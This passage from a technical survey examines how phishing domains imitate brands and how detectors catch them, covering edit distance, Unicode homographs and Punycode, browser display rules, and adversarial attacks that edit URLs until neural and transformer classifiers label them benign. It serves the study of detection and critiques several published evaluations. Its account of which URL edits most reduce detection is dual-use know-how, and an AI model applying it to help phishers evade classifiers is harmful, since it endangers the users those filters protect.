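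More recent studies measure the delay from registration, so their figures include any time the name sat unused. Lim and colleagues report a median of 16.3 days for domains that phishers registered themselves. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) reports a median of 60 days, although 30% of the domains were detected within a week. Both medians cover malicious names with and without a brand.

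### Recent counts

How many malicious names imitate a brand depends on where researchers look.

| Study | Names examined | Names that imitate a brand |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | 6,755 phishing URLs, February to April 2018 | 9%, in the registered domain |
| Lim and colleagues | 689,492 phishing domains, July 2021 to October 2024 | 36%, in the registered domain or subdomain |
| *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* | 100 domains from scam texts, published 2025 | 67% |
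| Mashood and Nabeel | 1,357,921 malicious domains, January to May 2026 | 8.4%, in the registered domain |

The 8.4% is not evidence that phishers have given up on brands. Mashood and Nabeel used domains flagged by at least five security engines on VirusTotal, a scanning service, so their data also include malware and other fraud. They took brand names from the 10,000 most popular sites rather than from a list of phishers' usual targets, and they didn't search subdomains.

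The text-message figure comes from a sample of 100 names, so the true share could be anywhere from 57% to 76%. A high share is plausible because text messages often show the bare address and give the recipient little else to judge it by. Some of the sampled names combined a misspelled brand with an extra word.

None of the four studies gives a separate figure for brands in subdomains.

### Matching names against a brand list

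The simplest detector removes the ending from a host name and checks whether what remains contains any brand on a list, ignoring domains known to belong to that brand. It finds `mailwren-refund.example`, and it also finds `mailwren.parcels.example` if it searches the subdomain. It misses names that misspell the brand by even one letter.

A fairly short list of brands seems to cover most impersonating domains. Lim and colleagues report that the 200 most impersonated brands cover 90% of the domains in their data, and 1,000 cover 97%. They took the targets from APWG's reports, and people who report phishing may recognise a global brand more readily than a local credit union, so these figures may understate the problem of unlisted brands. But most of the phishing domains that a brand list misses contain no brand at all.

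Short brand names and those that are common words produce more false matches. "Citi" is in "cities" and "citizen", "Bing" is in "plumbing", "IKEA" is in "bike and ride" once the spaces are removed, and "Cisco" is in "San Francisco". Kintis and colleagues dropped these brands for that reason, along with Apple and AT&T, and their cuts removed more than half of the 500 sites they started with.

Phishers impersonate some of these brands heavily. In Lim and colleagues' data, DHL ranks fourth among the targets, with 23,539 phishing domains, and Apple ranks seventh, with 11,253. Mashood and Nabeel's list leaves out DHL because it excludes names shorter than four letters.

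Their list also shows that a minimum length isn't enough. After they removed English words, 7,154 brand strings remained, including `logi`, which they attribute to Logitech, a maker of computer accessories. It matched 5,900 malicious domains, second only to WhatsApp with 19,511. But many of the `logi` matches probably have nothing to do with Logitech, because `logi` is also the start of `login`, a natural word for phishers to use.

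### Measuring the distance between names

To catch misspellings, a program can count how many edits separate a name from a brand. The usual measure is the Damerau-Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of deletions, insertions, substitutions and swaps of neighbouring characters that turns one string into the other. A common way to compute it starts from short prefixes. Let $d(i,j)$ be the number of edits needed to turn the first $i$ characters of string $a$ into the first $j$ characters of string $b$. With $d(i,0)=i$ and $d(0,j)=j$,

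$$d(i,j)=\min\begin{cases}d(i-1,j)+1 & \text{deletion}\\ d(i,j-1)+1 & \text{insertion}\\ d(i-1,j-1)+[a_i\neq b_j] & \text{match or substitution}\\ d(i-2,j-2)+1 & \text{swap, if } a_i=b_{j-1}\text{ and }a_{i-1}=b_j\end{cases}$$

The bracket is 1 if the two characters differ and 0 if they match. Both `mailwern` and `mailwreo` are one edit from `mailwren`, while `malewren` is two edits away and `mailwren-refund` is seven. Allowing seven edits would make no sense, since that many can turn an eight-letter name into almost any other.

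| Invented name | Brand list, registered domain only | Brand list, whole host name | At most one edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| `mailwern.example` | missed | missed | caught |
| `mailwreo.example` | missed | missed | caught |
| `malewren.example` | missed | missed | missed |
| `mailwren-refund.example` | caught | caught | missed |
| `mailwren.parcels.example` | missed | caught | missed |
| `mailwern-refund.example` | missed | missed | missed |

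The last name, a misspelled brand with a word added, gets past both methods. A program can catch it by splitting the name at the hyphen and comparing each piece with the brand. Without a hyphen, the program first has to guess where one word ends and the next begins, and each extra piece it checks could match a brand by accident.

Edit distance is less reliable for short names because one edit changes a larger share of the name. A single edit changes an eighth of Mailwren but half of BT. The words "nice", "dice" and "voice" are all one edit from Vice, a media company. Tian and colleagues matched 39,343 names to Vice, nearly six times as many as to Google. Vice and four other brands, all short or ordinary words, accounted for 15% of their matches. A detector could allow fewer edits for shorter brands, but for a name as short as BT it would have to require an exact match.

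Learned detectors can make similar mistakes. *MANTIS* (2025) describes a system for finding new malicious domains, and its error analysis links missed malicious domains to names without a suspicious brand. Names with hyphens or several digits in a row were more likely to cause false alarms.

### Look-alikes with innocent owners

Some names that resemble a brand were chosen for legitimate reasons. Agten and colleagues found that about 5% of their page visits led to real sites whose names happened to be one typo away from that of a popular site.

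Some look-alike names belong to the brand itself. Companies buy likely typos to keep them from squatters, and some add a word to their brand name to make a domain for their own products. PayPal, for instance, advertised its prepaid cards on a domain that joined its name to the word "prepaid". Kintis and colleagues argue that companies should use a path or a subdomain instead, because customers who see such domains learn to trust any name that contains the brand.

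How often a look-alike name belongs to the brand varies widely. Tian and colleagues visited squatted names with live sites and found that 1.7% redirected to the real brand's site. For Shutterfly, a photo-printing company, 76 of 111 did. Redirection doesn't prove ownership, since some squatters send visitors to the real site to collect a commission.

A domain name alone is usually not enough to tell who owns the domain. Mashood and Nabeel (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?*, gave four large language models a domain name and asked whether it belonged to a particular brand, using 36 brands that phishers often target. With only the name and their own memory to go on, the models wrongly rejected 74% to 92% of the domains the brands owned. When they could look up registration records, they wrongly rejected 20% to 33%. Part of this improvement comes from the test's design, because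 the researchers used the same kind of records to decide which domains the brands owned. Unfamiliarity with the brands is unlikely to fully explain the high error rate without the records, since the models could list many of the brands' domains from memory.

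## What do Unicode look-alike characters do to a URL classifier?

All the imitations of Mailwren so far use only the 37 characters that a plain domain name allows. An internationalized domain name (IDN) can also contain accented letters and letters from other alphabets, some of which look just like Latin ones. For example, most fonts draw the Cyrillic а and the Latin a the same way. A name that uses such characters to imitate another is called an IDN homograph. In 2002, two researchers registered a copy of Microsoft's domain with two Russian letters in it to show that the trick works.

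Every IDN also has a second, plain-ASCII spelling, so a classifier may receive a string quite unlike the one the victim sees.

### One name, several strings

*ShamFinder* (Suzuki, Chiba and colleagues, 2019) uses the example `facébook`, with an acute accent on the e. Unicode can store é as a single character or as a plain e followed by a separate accent, and the two look identical on screen. Software therefore has to normalize the name first by lower-casing it and merging the e and the accent into one character.

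The next step is encoding, because the domain name system handles only ASCII names, as the Unicode Consortium's *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) FAQ* explains. The encoding, Punycode, copies the ASCII letters in order (`facbook`), adds a hyphen, and then writes a number that records which letter is missing and where it belongs. In Unicode, é is character 233, and the first character beyond ASCII is 128. Seven letters leave eight places to insert another, so the encoder counts eight for each character it skips, plus three because é follows the first three letters:

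$$(233-128)\times 8 + 3 = 843$$

Punycode writes 843 with letters, where `a` is 0, `b` is 1 and so on. Here the first letter is the number of ones and the second is the number of 35s, so `d` (3) and `y` (24) give 3 + 24 × 35 = 843. A final `a` (0) ends the number. With the prefix `xn--`, which marks an encoded name, the result is `xn--facbook-dya`.

A classifier can read the name at any of these points.

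| Where the model reads the name | String | Trigrams of `facebook` still present | Edits from `facebook` |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the message, é as one character | `facébook` | 3 of 6 | 1 |
| In the message, accent stored separately | looks the same, one character longer | 4 of 6 | 1 |
| After eXpose's replacement of Unicode characters | `facxbook` | 3 of 6 | 1 |
| After a program that strips accents | `facebook` | 6 of 6 | 0 |
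| At the name lookup | `xn--facbook-dya` | 3 of 6 | 9 |

A brand matcher that allows one edit catches the Unicode form of the name in the message but misses the Punycode form at the lookup. A character n-gram model does better because `fac`, `boo` and `ook` are in both forms, but Punycode adds three hyphens and pieces such as `xn-` that every IDN shares, including legitimate ones. Whether the model treats `xn--` as a sign of a malicious URL depends on which IDNs were in its training data.

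When a look-alike name contains no Latin letters, its ASCII form preserves none of the brand name. In 2017, Xudong Zheng registered a copy of Apple's domain with `apple` spelled entirely in Cyrillic letters, which he described in *Phishing with Unicode Domains*. The name had no ASCII letters for Punycode to copy, so its encoded form is `xn--` followed by ten letters and digits that share no trigram with `apple`. To a lexical classifier, it looks like a random name. If given the Unicode form instead, eXpose would have received `xxxxx`.

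The effect on a subword transformer also depends on its tokenizer. The standard lower-case version of BERT removes accents before it looks up pieces, so `facébook` and `facebook` become the same input, and no training could teach the model to tell them apart. It doesn't convert Cyrillic letters to Latin ones, so a Cyrillic а would probably split the word into unusual pieces. RoBERTa's tokenizer works on bytes and keeps the accent, so it would probably produce `fac`, a piece for é, and `book`. Maneriker and colleagues tested URLTran on look-alike characters, among other alterations.

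Certificates, DNS logs and lists of registered names contain the Punycode form, while messages can contain either Punycode or Unicode. A classifier trained on one form and used on the other would receive strings that were rare in its training data. Punycode applies only to the host name, and an é in the path usually becomes `%C3%A9` instead.

To check whether two host names are the same, specification.website's *Internationalised Domain Names (IDN)*, a guide for web developers, recommends first converting both to ASCII. Checking whether they look the same requires the Unicode form instead. *PhishMatch* (2021), a layered phishing detector, converts Punycode back to Unicode, replaces look-alike characters with Latin letters, and compares the result with popular domains. If there is no exact match, it looks for misspellings. A lexical classifier could take both the ASCII and Unicode forms as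 input, along with the result of that comparison.

### Look-alike tables

That replacement step needs a table, such as the Unicode Consortium's `confusables.txt`, which maps characters to others that resemble them. Replacing every character in a name with its representative in the table gives the name's skeleton, and two names with the same skeleton are likely to be mistaken for each other.

Suzuki and colleagues found that only 980 of the table's 9,605 characters were among the 123,006 that the rules then allowed in domain names. The table also lacks most accented letters. The skeleton of `facébook`, for example, still has its accent, and *PhishMatch* gives this gap as a reason not to rely on the table alone. Stripping accents solves this but causes a different problem, because some companies' names are correctly spelled with accents. In *Funny Accents*, Le Pochat, Van Goethem and Joosen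 (2019) generated 15,276 accented names that the owners of popular sites might want. About 43% were free for anyone to register, and registries did not allow another 9% to be registered, even by the brand's owner.

### When a browser shows Punycode

Browsers use similar tables to decide which form of a name to show in the address bar. Chromium's *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) in Google Chrome* describes the rules Chrome applies to each part of the host name between dots. Chrome shows Punycode if a part mixes Latin, Cyrillic or Greek letters, and it allows plain Latin letters to mix only with Chinese, Japanese or Korean writing. It also shows Punycode if every letter is a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin one and the domain ending isn't one where Cyrillic names are common. This last rule covers Zheng's demonstration, which passed the earlier mixing test because it used a single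 alphabet.

Neither rule applies to `facébook`. The é is a Latin letter, although Suzuki and colleagues present the name as a case of mixed scripts. Chrome's current rules cover it with a separate check, which removes accents from the registered domain, computes the skeleton and shows Punycode if the result is identical to a top domain.

So protection against accents depends on how popular the brand is. `mailwrén.example` would probably appear with its accent if Mailwren isn't on Chrome's list. An imitation that adds a word to a famous brand's name doesn't have the same skeleton either. Chrome also shows a full-page warning when a host name has the same skeleton as one of the top 500 domains or a site the user has recently used, which could still protect a regular Mailwren customer.

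According to Punycoder's *IDN homograph attack*, a reference page updated in September 2026, Firefox checks script combinations, confusable letters and the context of accents, and some of these checks depend on the domain ending. Safari combines a list of allowed scripts with look-alike checks and exceptions for particular endings. Edge has used Chrome's policy since 2020.

The most thorough test of these rules, *Assessing Browser-level Defense against IDN-based Phishing* (Hu, Jan and colleagues, 2021), covered versions of five desktop and two mobile browsers released between January 2015 and April 2020. The team gave each browser more than 9,000 names designed to test its rules and recorded which ones it displayed in Unicode. Every browser's rules had gaps, and Chrome had reversed some of its rules to allow certain look-alikes again. The team also reported to Mozilla that browsers still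 displayed Unicode for names with letters from Latin Extended-A, a block of mostly accented letters, and for imitations of `.gov` and `.mil` names.

Hu and colleagues also tested 1,855 registered homographs. According to Punycoder, Chrome showed Punycode for 64.1% of them, Safari for 9.7% and Firefox for 6.1%. Even Chrome left about 670 names looking like the brands they imitated, though these figures may not hold for today's browsers.

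Whether a browser displays the Unicode or ASCII form of a name has little effect on a classifier, since the browser looks up the ASCII name either way. The choice mainly affects what the victim sees after clicking. Email and office programs have their own display rules, and Punycoder cites a 2022 Bitdefender analysis that found Outlook, Word and Excel showed the Unicode form when a user hovered over a link.

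### What registries allow

Some look-alike domain names can't exist because the registry that runs the domain ending won't register them. Japan's `.jp` allows only ASCII letters, digits and hyphens, the two Japanese syllabaries and a subset of Chinese characters, so nobody can register an accented Latin name there. In May 2019, `.com` allowed characters from 97 Unicode blocks.

According to a Chromium commit message, the major registries already refuse names that mix Latin with anything but Chinese, Japanese or Korean. Guidelines from ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, also restrict script mixing, and the current version has applied to generic domain endings under contract with ICANN since April 2025. But a look-alike name written entirely in Cyrillic, or in Latin with accents, still meets a single-script rule.

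Registry limits don't apply to subdomains, so the owner of `parcels.example` can create a subdomain with any encoded name. Chrome would still check that subdomain for mixed alphabets, but it compares only the registered domain with popular domains.

Some look-alikes imitate names written in non-Latin scripts. The Chinese character 工 and the Japanese katakana エ look almost the same, and Chrome allows the two scripts in one name because ordinary Japanese mixes them. In 2019, Suzuki and colleagues found no browser that could identify this kind of imitation.

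### Comparing letters as pictures

Suzuki and colleagues built a larger table, SimChar, by having a program compare the shapes of characters. They drew each of 52,457 permitted characters from one free font, GNU Unifont, as a black-and-white image of 32 by 32 pixels. For each pair of images $I_1$ and $I_2$, the program counted the pixels that differ:

$$\Delta=\sum_{i=0}^{31}\sum_{j=0}^{31}\left|I_1(i,j)-I_2(i,j)\right|$$

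The table lists pairs of characters with a $\Delta$ of 4 or less, excluding characters with fewer than 10 black pixels, such as many punctuation marks. Comparing all of the roughly 1.4 billion pairs took 10.9 hours on one server.

The researchers chose the four-pixel limit by looking at examples, then checked it with paid volunteers who rated pairs from 1 (very distinct) to 5 (very confusing). The average rating fell from 3.57 at four pixels to 2.57 at five, so the cutoff seems reasonable for this font, though a pair that looks identical in Unifont may look different in the font on someone's phone. SimChar has 351 look-alikes for the lower-case Latin letters, compared with 141 in Unicode's table. For e alone, it has 26, compared with 3. The two tables overlap little. For o, for example, SimChar found mostly accented versions, while Unicode's table has mostly round characters from other scripts.

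ShamFinder compares each IDN with every brand name of the same length, one position at a time. A match requires each pair of characters to be identical or listed in one of the tables. The comparison also identifies the altered letter, so a warning could highlight it. ShamFinder can't find a homograph with a letter missing or a word added, because the lengths differ.

In May 2019, `.com` had 141.2 million names, of which 955,512 were IDNs. Suzuki and colleagues compared these IDNs with the 10,000 most popular `.com` sites and looked up the matches on three blacklists.

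| Table used | Imitations found | On hpHosts | On Google Safe Browsing | On Symantec's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicode's table | 436 | 28 | 2 | 1 |
| SimChar | 3,110 | 222 | 12 | 7 |
| Both | 3,280 | 242 | 13 | 8 |

Adding SimChar increased the number of imitations found about 7.5 times. But only 1 IDN in 291 was an imitation, and two-thirds of the IDNs were Chinese, Korean or Japanese. A classifier that treats `xn--` alone as suspicious would therefore mostly flag names that people write in their own languages.

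Few of the imitations were confirmed threats. The volunteer-maintained list hpHosts contained 7.4% of them, and Google's list contained 0.4%. Of the 1,647 with a working web server, 693 were parked or for sale, and 178 redirected to the real brand's site, probably because the brand had bought them. The most looked-up homograph, with 615,447 recorded lookups, was a phishing site imitating Gmail that was still running in September 2019. It used cloaking, sending visitors to different sites depending on their browser. The second most looked-up was `döviz`, the Turkish word for foreign currency, which led to an ordinary portal.

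### Homograph classifiers

Other researchers compared images of whole names and flagged any name whose similarity score exceeded a threshold. They often used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which equals 1 for identical images. *Improving Homograph Attack Classification* (Thao, 2020) shows that this method is unreliable. Two unrelated two-letter domains that differ by one letter scored 0.997, while a real imitation of a cryptocurrency exchange with one accented letter scored only 0.916. Any threshold low enough to catch the imitation would therefore also flag the unrelated pair. Short names cause similar errors with edit distance.

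Thao instead computes the similarity of each pair of corresponding characters and averages them:

$$\text{SSIM}(D_x,D_y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{SSIM}\big(I(x_i),I(y_i)\big)$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the $i$-th characters of two names of length $n$, and $I$ is the image of a character. If the lengths differ, the score is 0. The classifier combines this average with 199 yes-or-no features, each recording whether a particular character occurs in the name. On 3,143 names, an ensemble of decision trees had an accuracy of 96.91% and a false-positive rate of 3.45%. The best earlier method, which used image similarity alone, had an accuracy of 95.10% and a false-positive rate of 5.60%.

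The character features did better on names with an average similarity below about 0.96, where many letters had changed, while image similarity did better above 0.989.

The test was probably easier than real use. The 2,070 harmless names were generated to look very different from the brand, while a real filter has to handle names like `döviz`. Even if the false-positive rate stayed at 3.45%, the classifier would wrongly flag about 33,000 of the `.com` IDNs in the ShamFinder data, roughly ten times the number of real imitations. ShamFinder's stricter matching produces a much shorter list, but it misses anything outside its tables.

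### How well people spot the difference

Thao, Sawaya and colleagues (2019), in *Human Factors in Homograph Attack Recognition*, showed 18 domain names to 2,067 internet users in Japan and asked whether each was safe and why. An answer counted as correct only if the reason was valid. Nobody answered correctly for three names that looked identical to the brand's, and four people (0.19%) did for a fourth name with a similarity score of 0.999. An average of 16.6% answered correctly for seven names with more visible alterations.

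Without the requirement for a reason, between 31% and 63% of participants called each of the four near-perfect copies unsafe, although almost none could have seen a difference. They also called the seven genuine names unsafe 68% to 94% of the time. Many of these were less familiar addresses, such as a brand's regional site. Participants seem to have judged mostly by familiarity and general suspicion.

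People did better in a study by the browser researchers. *Robustifying Machine Learning based Security Applications* (Jan, 2020) reports 6,510 answers from people who saw a screenshot of a real page, with either the true name or a homograph in the address bar, and had to say whether the name was the brand's. They were right about 94.6% of the true names, 48.5% of the homographs that browsers block and 55.2% of those that get through. The homographs that get past browsers may therefore be slightly easier to spot, but people still missed almost half of them. People who are trying to log in would probably do worse, since the study's question directed attention to the address bar.

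### How common the threat is

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to give the share of phishing that uses IDNs, so the available counts are older or indirect. CircleID (2024) describes a search of more than 58 billion rows of DNS data from June 2024, which produced a sample of 63,105 host names containing native-language characters. The sample includes all kinds of IDNs, most of which may be harmless.

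Nadler (2020), in *Watch Your Step*, measured homograph lookups by real devices for Akamai, a company that carries internet traffic. By Punycoder's account, Nadler found 6,670 active homographs in 32 days, about 67 new ones a day, and 29,071 devices that looked up at least one. Most devices made only two to five lookups, which fits people following links by accident. But a lookup doesn't prove that a site was malicious, and the ShamFinder results suggest that many of the sites weren't.

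Plain-ASCII imitations are far more numerous than Unicode homographs. In ShamFinder, Suzuki and colleagues found 242 blacklisted homographs of 10,000 sites, while the data from Kintis and colleagues contained 21,173 abusive combosquatting names for only 268 trademarks. The ratio of 87 to 1 is very rough because the two studies used different years and blacklists, and ShamFinder covered only `.com`. But eco, a German internet industry association, also calls phishing with IDN homographs rare. Phishers have little reason to prefer homographs when a correctly spelled brand with an extra word is easy to register and browsers display it as written.

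## How much do small character changes reduce detection?

A lexical classifier uses only the characters in a URL, so an edit as small as an added hyphen or the accent in `facébook` may change its verdict. Some researchers test this by taking a URL that a classifier flags and editing it until the classifier classifies it as benign. Others slightly edit a harmless URL, label the result malicious and count how often the classifier misses it. Detection falls sharply in both kinds of test, but a miss in the second kind isn't always a mistake, because the edited URL may still be harmless.

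### The problem as a search

Write $f$ for the classifier and $u$ for the seed URL. In the case of a malicious seed, the attacker looks for another URL, $u'$, such that

$$f(u)=\text{malicious},\qquad f(u')=\text{benign},\qquad d(u,u')\le k,\qquad u'\in R$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between the two URLs, $k$ caps it, and $R$ is the set of URLs that would work in practice.

The template comes from research on fooling image classifiers, where $d$ is normally an $L_p$ norm. If $\Delta_i$ is the change in the value of pixel $i$, then

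$$\|\Delta\|_p=\Big(\sum_i|\Delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

When this number is small enough, a person sees the same picture. Rasheed, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Featureless Deep Learning Malicious URLs Detection*, call the measure meaningless for text. Computers store characters as numbers, but these are only labels and don't reflect how similar the characters look. The codes for `o` and `n` differ by 1 and those for `o` and `0` by 63, while the Latin a and the Cyrillic а, which look identical, differ by 975. Adding one letter in front of `mailwren` also shifts all the original letters by one place, so a place-by-place comparison finds a difference everywhere. A pixel can become slightly darker, but a character can only be replaced with a different character.

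Rasheed and colleagues therefore use edit distance, the count of character changes that brand matchers also use. It solves the position problem but treats every replacement alike, so a Cyrillic а and a `q` are both one edit away from a Latin a. Estimating what a victim would notice also requires a measure of visual similarity.

Closeness to the seed URL may matter less than the formula suggests. A victim who receives a phishing link has never seen the seed and can't tell that the phisher changed it, so the link doesn't need to resemble the seed the way a doctored photograph needs to resemble the original. The phisher has to stay close to a brand name if the link relies on one, but can otherwise change the URL freely.

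### Which changes an attacker can make

The set $R$ stands for the realizability constraints. The URL must be valid, so each part of the host name between dots can contain only letters, digits and hyphens, can have at most 63 characters, and can't start or end with a hyphen. The attacker must be able to obtain the name, so nobody else can hold it and the registry must be willing to sell it. The edited URL must also open the phishing page.

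These constraints limit some parts of a URL much more than others. Changing one letter of a registered domain means buying another domain and setting up the page there, whereas someone who runs a site can move a file to a new path as often as they like. Most pages also ignore unexpected query values. Rasheed and colleagues therefore let their attack replace whole paths and queries but only a few characters of the host name.

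Even that limit is too strict for phishers who own a domain, because the paper treats the host name as a single registered unit and ignores subdomains, which they can add for free. It is too loose for an intruder on a hacked website, who can't change the host name at all.

### Changing the numbers instead of the URL

Some researchers alter the numerical features that a classifier computes from a URL, rather than the URL itself. Rasheed and colleagues mention earlier work of this kind, including a study that counted how many features an attacker would have to change and what each change would cost. The approach suits classifiers built on hand-crafted features. It also suits zeroth-order attacks, which change each input slightly and use the resulting changes in score to estimate the gradient that a white-box attacker could compute directly.

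An attack that changes feature values directly may produce values that no URL can have. The invented Examplebank address from the start has 69 characters, 3 dots, 1 hyphen and an entropy of 4.75 bits. An attack on those values might find that the classifier accepts 0.4 dots and an entropy of 6.3 bits. No string has 0.4 dots, and the entropy of a 69-character string can't exceed 6.11 bits. Rounding the dots to zero doesn't help, because a registered domain needs at least one dot. The features also depend on each other, so removing a dot from a host name changes its length and entropy.

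An evasion rate measured on feature vectors is therefore best treated as an upper limit for real URLs. The vectors within the allowed distance include those of every real URL in that range, along with many that match no URL. A perfect search among real URLs could therefore at most equal a perfect search among vectors, and it might do far worse.

### Editing malicious URLs until they pass

Rasheed and colleagues worked directly with the URL strings. They trained three neural networks on a public collection of 450,176 URLs, 23% of them malicious. One network read characters, one read words, and the third, modelled on URLNet, read both.

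Their attack needs the classifier's probabilities but not its internals. It first estimates how much each piece of a malicious URL contributes to the verdict, by deleting the piece and scoring what remains:

$$S(t)\propto P_{\text{mal}}(u)-P_{\text{mal}}(u\text{ without }t)$$

Suppose a classifier gives a URL a 97% probability of being malicious, 55% without its path and 93% without its query. Removing the path lowers the probability more, so the path ranks higher and the attack changes it first. A similar calculation on benign URLs finds the pieces that make a URL look most harmless, and the attack uses these as replacements. It continues down the ranking until the classifier calls the URL benign or the allowance runs out.

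With an allowance of five host-name characters, plus replacement of the other parts, the attack reduced the accuracy of the combined network by 56.3%, the character network by 60.1% and the word network by 67.5%. (The paper's conclusion gives 77% for the word network, without explaining the difference.)

In these results, "accuracy" means the share of malicious URLs that each network still recognised after the attack. Accuracy on the whole collection would fall by at most 23 percentage points even if the attack hid every malicious URL, because only 23% of the URLs were malicious. If the combined network originally caught 95% of malicious URLs, it would have caught about 39% after the attack, or 42% if the reduction is relative rather than in percentage points.

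The word network probably did worst because it replaced any word that appeared only once in the training data with a shared "unknown" entry, so changing one letter could stop it from using what it had learned about a word. Replacing a path with one from a benign site also supplied words that the network associated with harmless URLs. Rasheed and colleagues blame the huge, open-ended vocabulary of URLs in general.

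The five-character limit applies only to the host name. The headline figures also include path replacements, which could add dozens of edits for a 30-character path. Detection didn't fall much until the attack could alter more than two characters of the host name. Changing five would leave only three letters of `mailwren` in place, so a phisher who needs a recognisable brand in the domain couldn't change that many.

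Random edits did much less damage. Rasheed and colleagues compared four versions of the attack with part of the scoring removed. The most effective version chose its targets at random but picked the replacements by score, and it did better than the version with scored targets and random replacements. Knowing what a classifier scores as harmless therefore seems to help an attacker more than knowing which part of the URL triggered detection. This is a problem for defenders because anyone can get a rough idea of what harmless URLs look like from popular websites, although scoring the pieces exactly still takes many queries.

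The attack used the networks' probabilities, but a browser warning gives only a yes or no, so most phishers would have much less information. Real attacks could be easier in another respect, because the three networks flagged a URL whenever its probability of being malicious was above 50%. A service that tolerates only 0.01% false alarms would probably need a much higher threshold, so an attacker would not have to lower the score as far. Rasheed and colleagues also tested only networks they had trained themselves, on one dataset. They considered it illegal to test commercial systems, which in any case combine several methods. The new host names were supposed to be unregistered, but the paper describes no lookup to confirm it.

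### Altering benign URLs and calling them phishing

For URLTran, the transformer trained on Microsoft's browsing data, Maneriker and colleagues created altered URLs without consulting the classifier. They used three changes.

The homoglyph change replaces one randomly chosen character of the domain with a Latin or Cyrillic look-alike. The compound attack puts hyphens between the English words in a domain name, so `oakstreetbakery.example` becomes `oak-street-bakery.example`. The program checks whether the name is a dictionary word or can be split entirely into dictionary words, so it leaves a made-up name like `zorvik` unchanged. Maneriker and colleagues labelled URLs with either change as phishing.

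Parameter reordering changes the order of the parameters after the question mark, turning `?session=48213&lang=en` into `?lang=en&session=48213`. The URL normally still opens the same page, so its label stays the same. Reordering is a useful control because a classifier that reacted to any change would raise false alarms on the reordered URLs.

The program altered each URL with a probability of one half, choosing among the three changes with equal probability, and also kept the original in the test set. Maneriker and colleagues plot the results as a curve and call the drop in performance significant. Retraining on altered URLs reversed the drop.

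The way the test set was built explains much of the drop. If every attempted change succeeded, the program would have added about 595,000 URLs labeled as phishing to a test set with only 8,742 genuine phishing URLs, or 68 for each. Some names can't be split into words, but the homoglyph changes alone would outnumber genuine phishing URLs by about 34 to 1. The curve after the attack therefore mainly measures whether URLTran, which was trained to call ordinary sites benign, flags those sites when one character changes, and measures almost nothing about whether it still catches phishing.

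The homoglyph test also uses the Unicode form of a name. A browser converts the name to Punycode before looking it up, so the test is closer to scanning message text than to checking URLs in a browser, where the data came from. The paper's example of URLTran's input is entirely in lower case, which suggests that URLTran uses the version of BERT that strips accents. If so, an accented look-alike and its benign original were the same input with opposite labels.

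### The hyphen test in later papers

Later papers mostly kept the hyphens and dropped the other changes. Bozkir, Dalgic and Aydos (2023) published GramBeddings, a detector that combines character n-grams with several kinds of neural network. They adapted the compound attack and released a balanced set of 800,000 URLs that others later used. *PMANet* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) credits GramBeddings with the attack and Maneriker and colleagues with the choice of the hyphen, while *TransURL* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) traces the whole idea to URLTran.

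PMANet and TransURL are both built on CharBERT, a language model that processes characters alongside subwords. The test set for both was supposed to contain 80,000 benign URLs, 40,000 ordinary malicious URLs and 40,000 altered benign URLs labelled malicious. A subword tokenizer replaced the English dictionary, so the hyphens could fall in the middle of a word.

CURL-IP, a detector from *IP-Augmented Multi-Modal Malicious URL Detection* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2025), uses the same mixture with URLs from another collection. It takes the site's IP address as well as the URL, so it is not a purely lexical classifier.

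The table shows the published results. The share of benign URLs flagged is a calculation from the precision, recall and accuracy in the papers.

| Test by | Detector | Accuracy | Malicious URLs caught | Benign URLs flagged | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, for TransURL | URLNet | 76.1% | 56.4% | about 7% | 0.804 |
| same test | GramBeddings | 70.2% | unclear | unclear | unclear |
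| same test | TransURL | 90.2% | 81.0% | about 2% | 0.984 |
| Liu and colleagues, for PMANet | PMANet | not stated | about 80% | 0.1% | 0.994 |
| Tian and colleagues, for CURL-IP | URLBERT | 68.5% | 96.9% | about 60% | 0.853 |
| same test | TransURL | 88.1% | 96.6% | about 20% | 0.970 |
| same test | CURL-IP | 94.0% | 93.6% | about 6% | 0.981 |

The GramBeddings row has the same value, 0.8564, for recall, F1 (which combines precision and recall) and area under the curve. The stated precision and recall would give an F1 of about 0.71, so at least one of the numbers is wrong.

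The other two rows from the TransURL test have a smaller discrepancy. Their accuracy, precision and recall imply that 46.2% of the test set is malicious, instead of the intended 50%. With 80,000 benign and 40,000 ordinary malicious URLs, the set would contain about 28,700 altered URLs instead of 40,000. Perhaps some names couldn't be split.

On the mixture implied by the figures, a detector that classified every ordinary URL correctly and missed every altered one would catch 58% of the malicious URLs and have an accuracy of 81%. URLNet did slightly worse, catching 56% with an accuracy of 76%. Its accuracy on the ordinary GramBeddings test was at most 97.4%, so most of the drop could come from URLNet classifying an altered URL the same way as the benign one it came from.

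TransURL and PMANet must have flagged many of the altered URLs. Let $a$ be the altered share of the malicious URLs and $R$ the share of all malicious URLs caught. Even a detector that caught every ordinary malicious URL would need to catch at least this share of the altered ones:

$$r_{\text{altered}}\ge\frac{R-(1-a)}{a}$$

The result is 60% for PMANet, with the intended mixture and $R$ at 80%, and about 55% for TransURL, with the mixture implied by its figures.

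Rows from different tests aren't comparable, because the URLs, training data and splitting method all differed. TransURL caught 81% of malicious URLs and flagged 2% of benign ones in its own test, but caught 97% and flagged 20% in the CURL-IP test. CURL-IP also led URLBERT before any URLs were altered. With all the training data, its accuracy on ordinary URLs was 98.0%, compared with 76.8% for URLBERT. If the fully trained versions were also used in the altered-URL test, 21 of the 25 points between them in that test already existed on ordinary URLs.

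None of these is an independent check either. Yanbin Wang co-authored the PMANet, TransURL and CURL-IP papers, and *URL2Graph++*, which also includes a test on synthetic altered URLs. Each paper introduces a new detector and reports that it beat the alternatives. The figures may still be right, but a group with no detector to promote might tune the older systems more carefully.

### Random addresses in the CURL-IP test

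CURL-IP needs an IP address for every URL, but invented URLs have none. Tian and colleagues generated an address for each altered URL from a hash, which turns text into an apparently random number.

Their data show the side effects. IP addresses that begin with 224 or higher make up one-eighth of all possible addresses and are reserved for purposes other than ordinary websites. One-eighth of 40,000 is 5,000, and the malicious half of the test set contains 4,990 such addresses, while the benign half contains none. In the much larger dataset for the ordinary test, only 13 of about 800,000 URLs have one.

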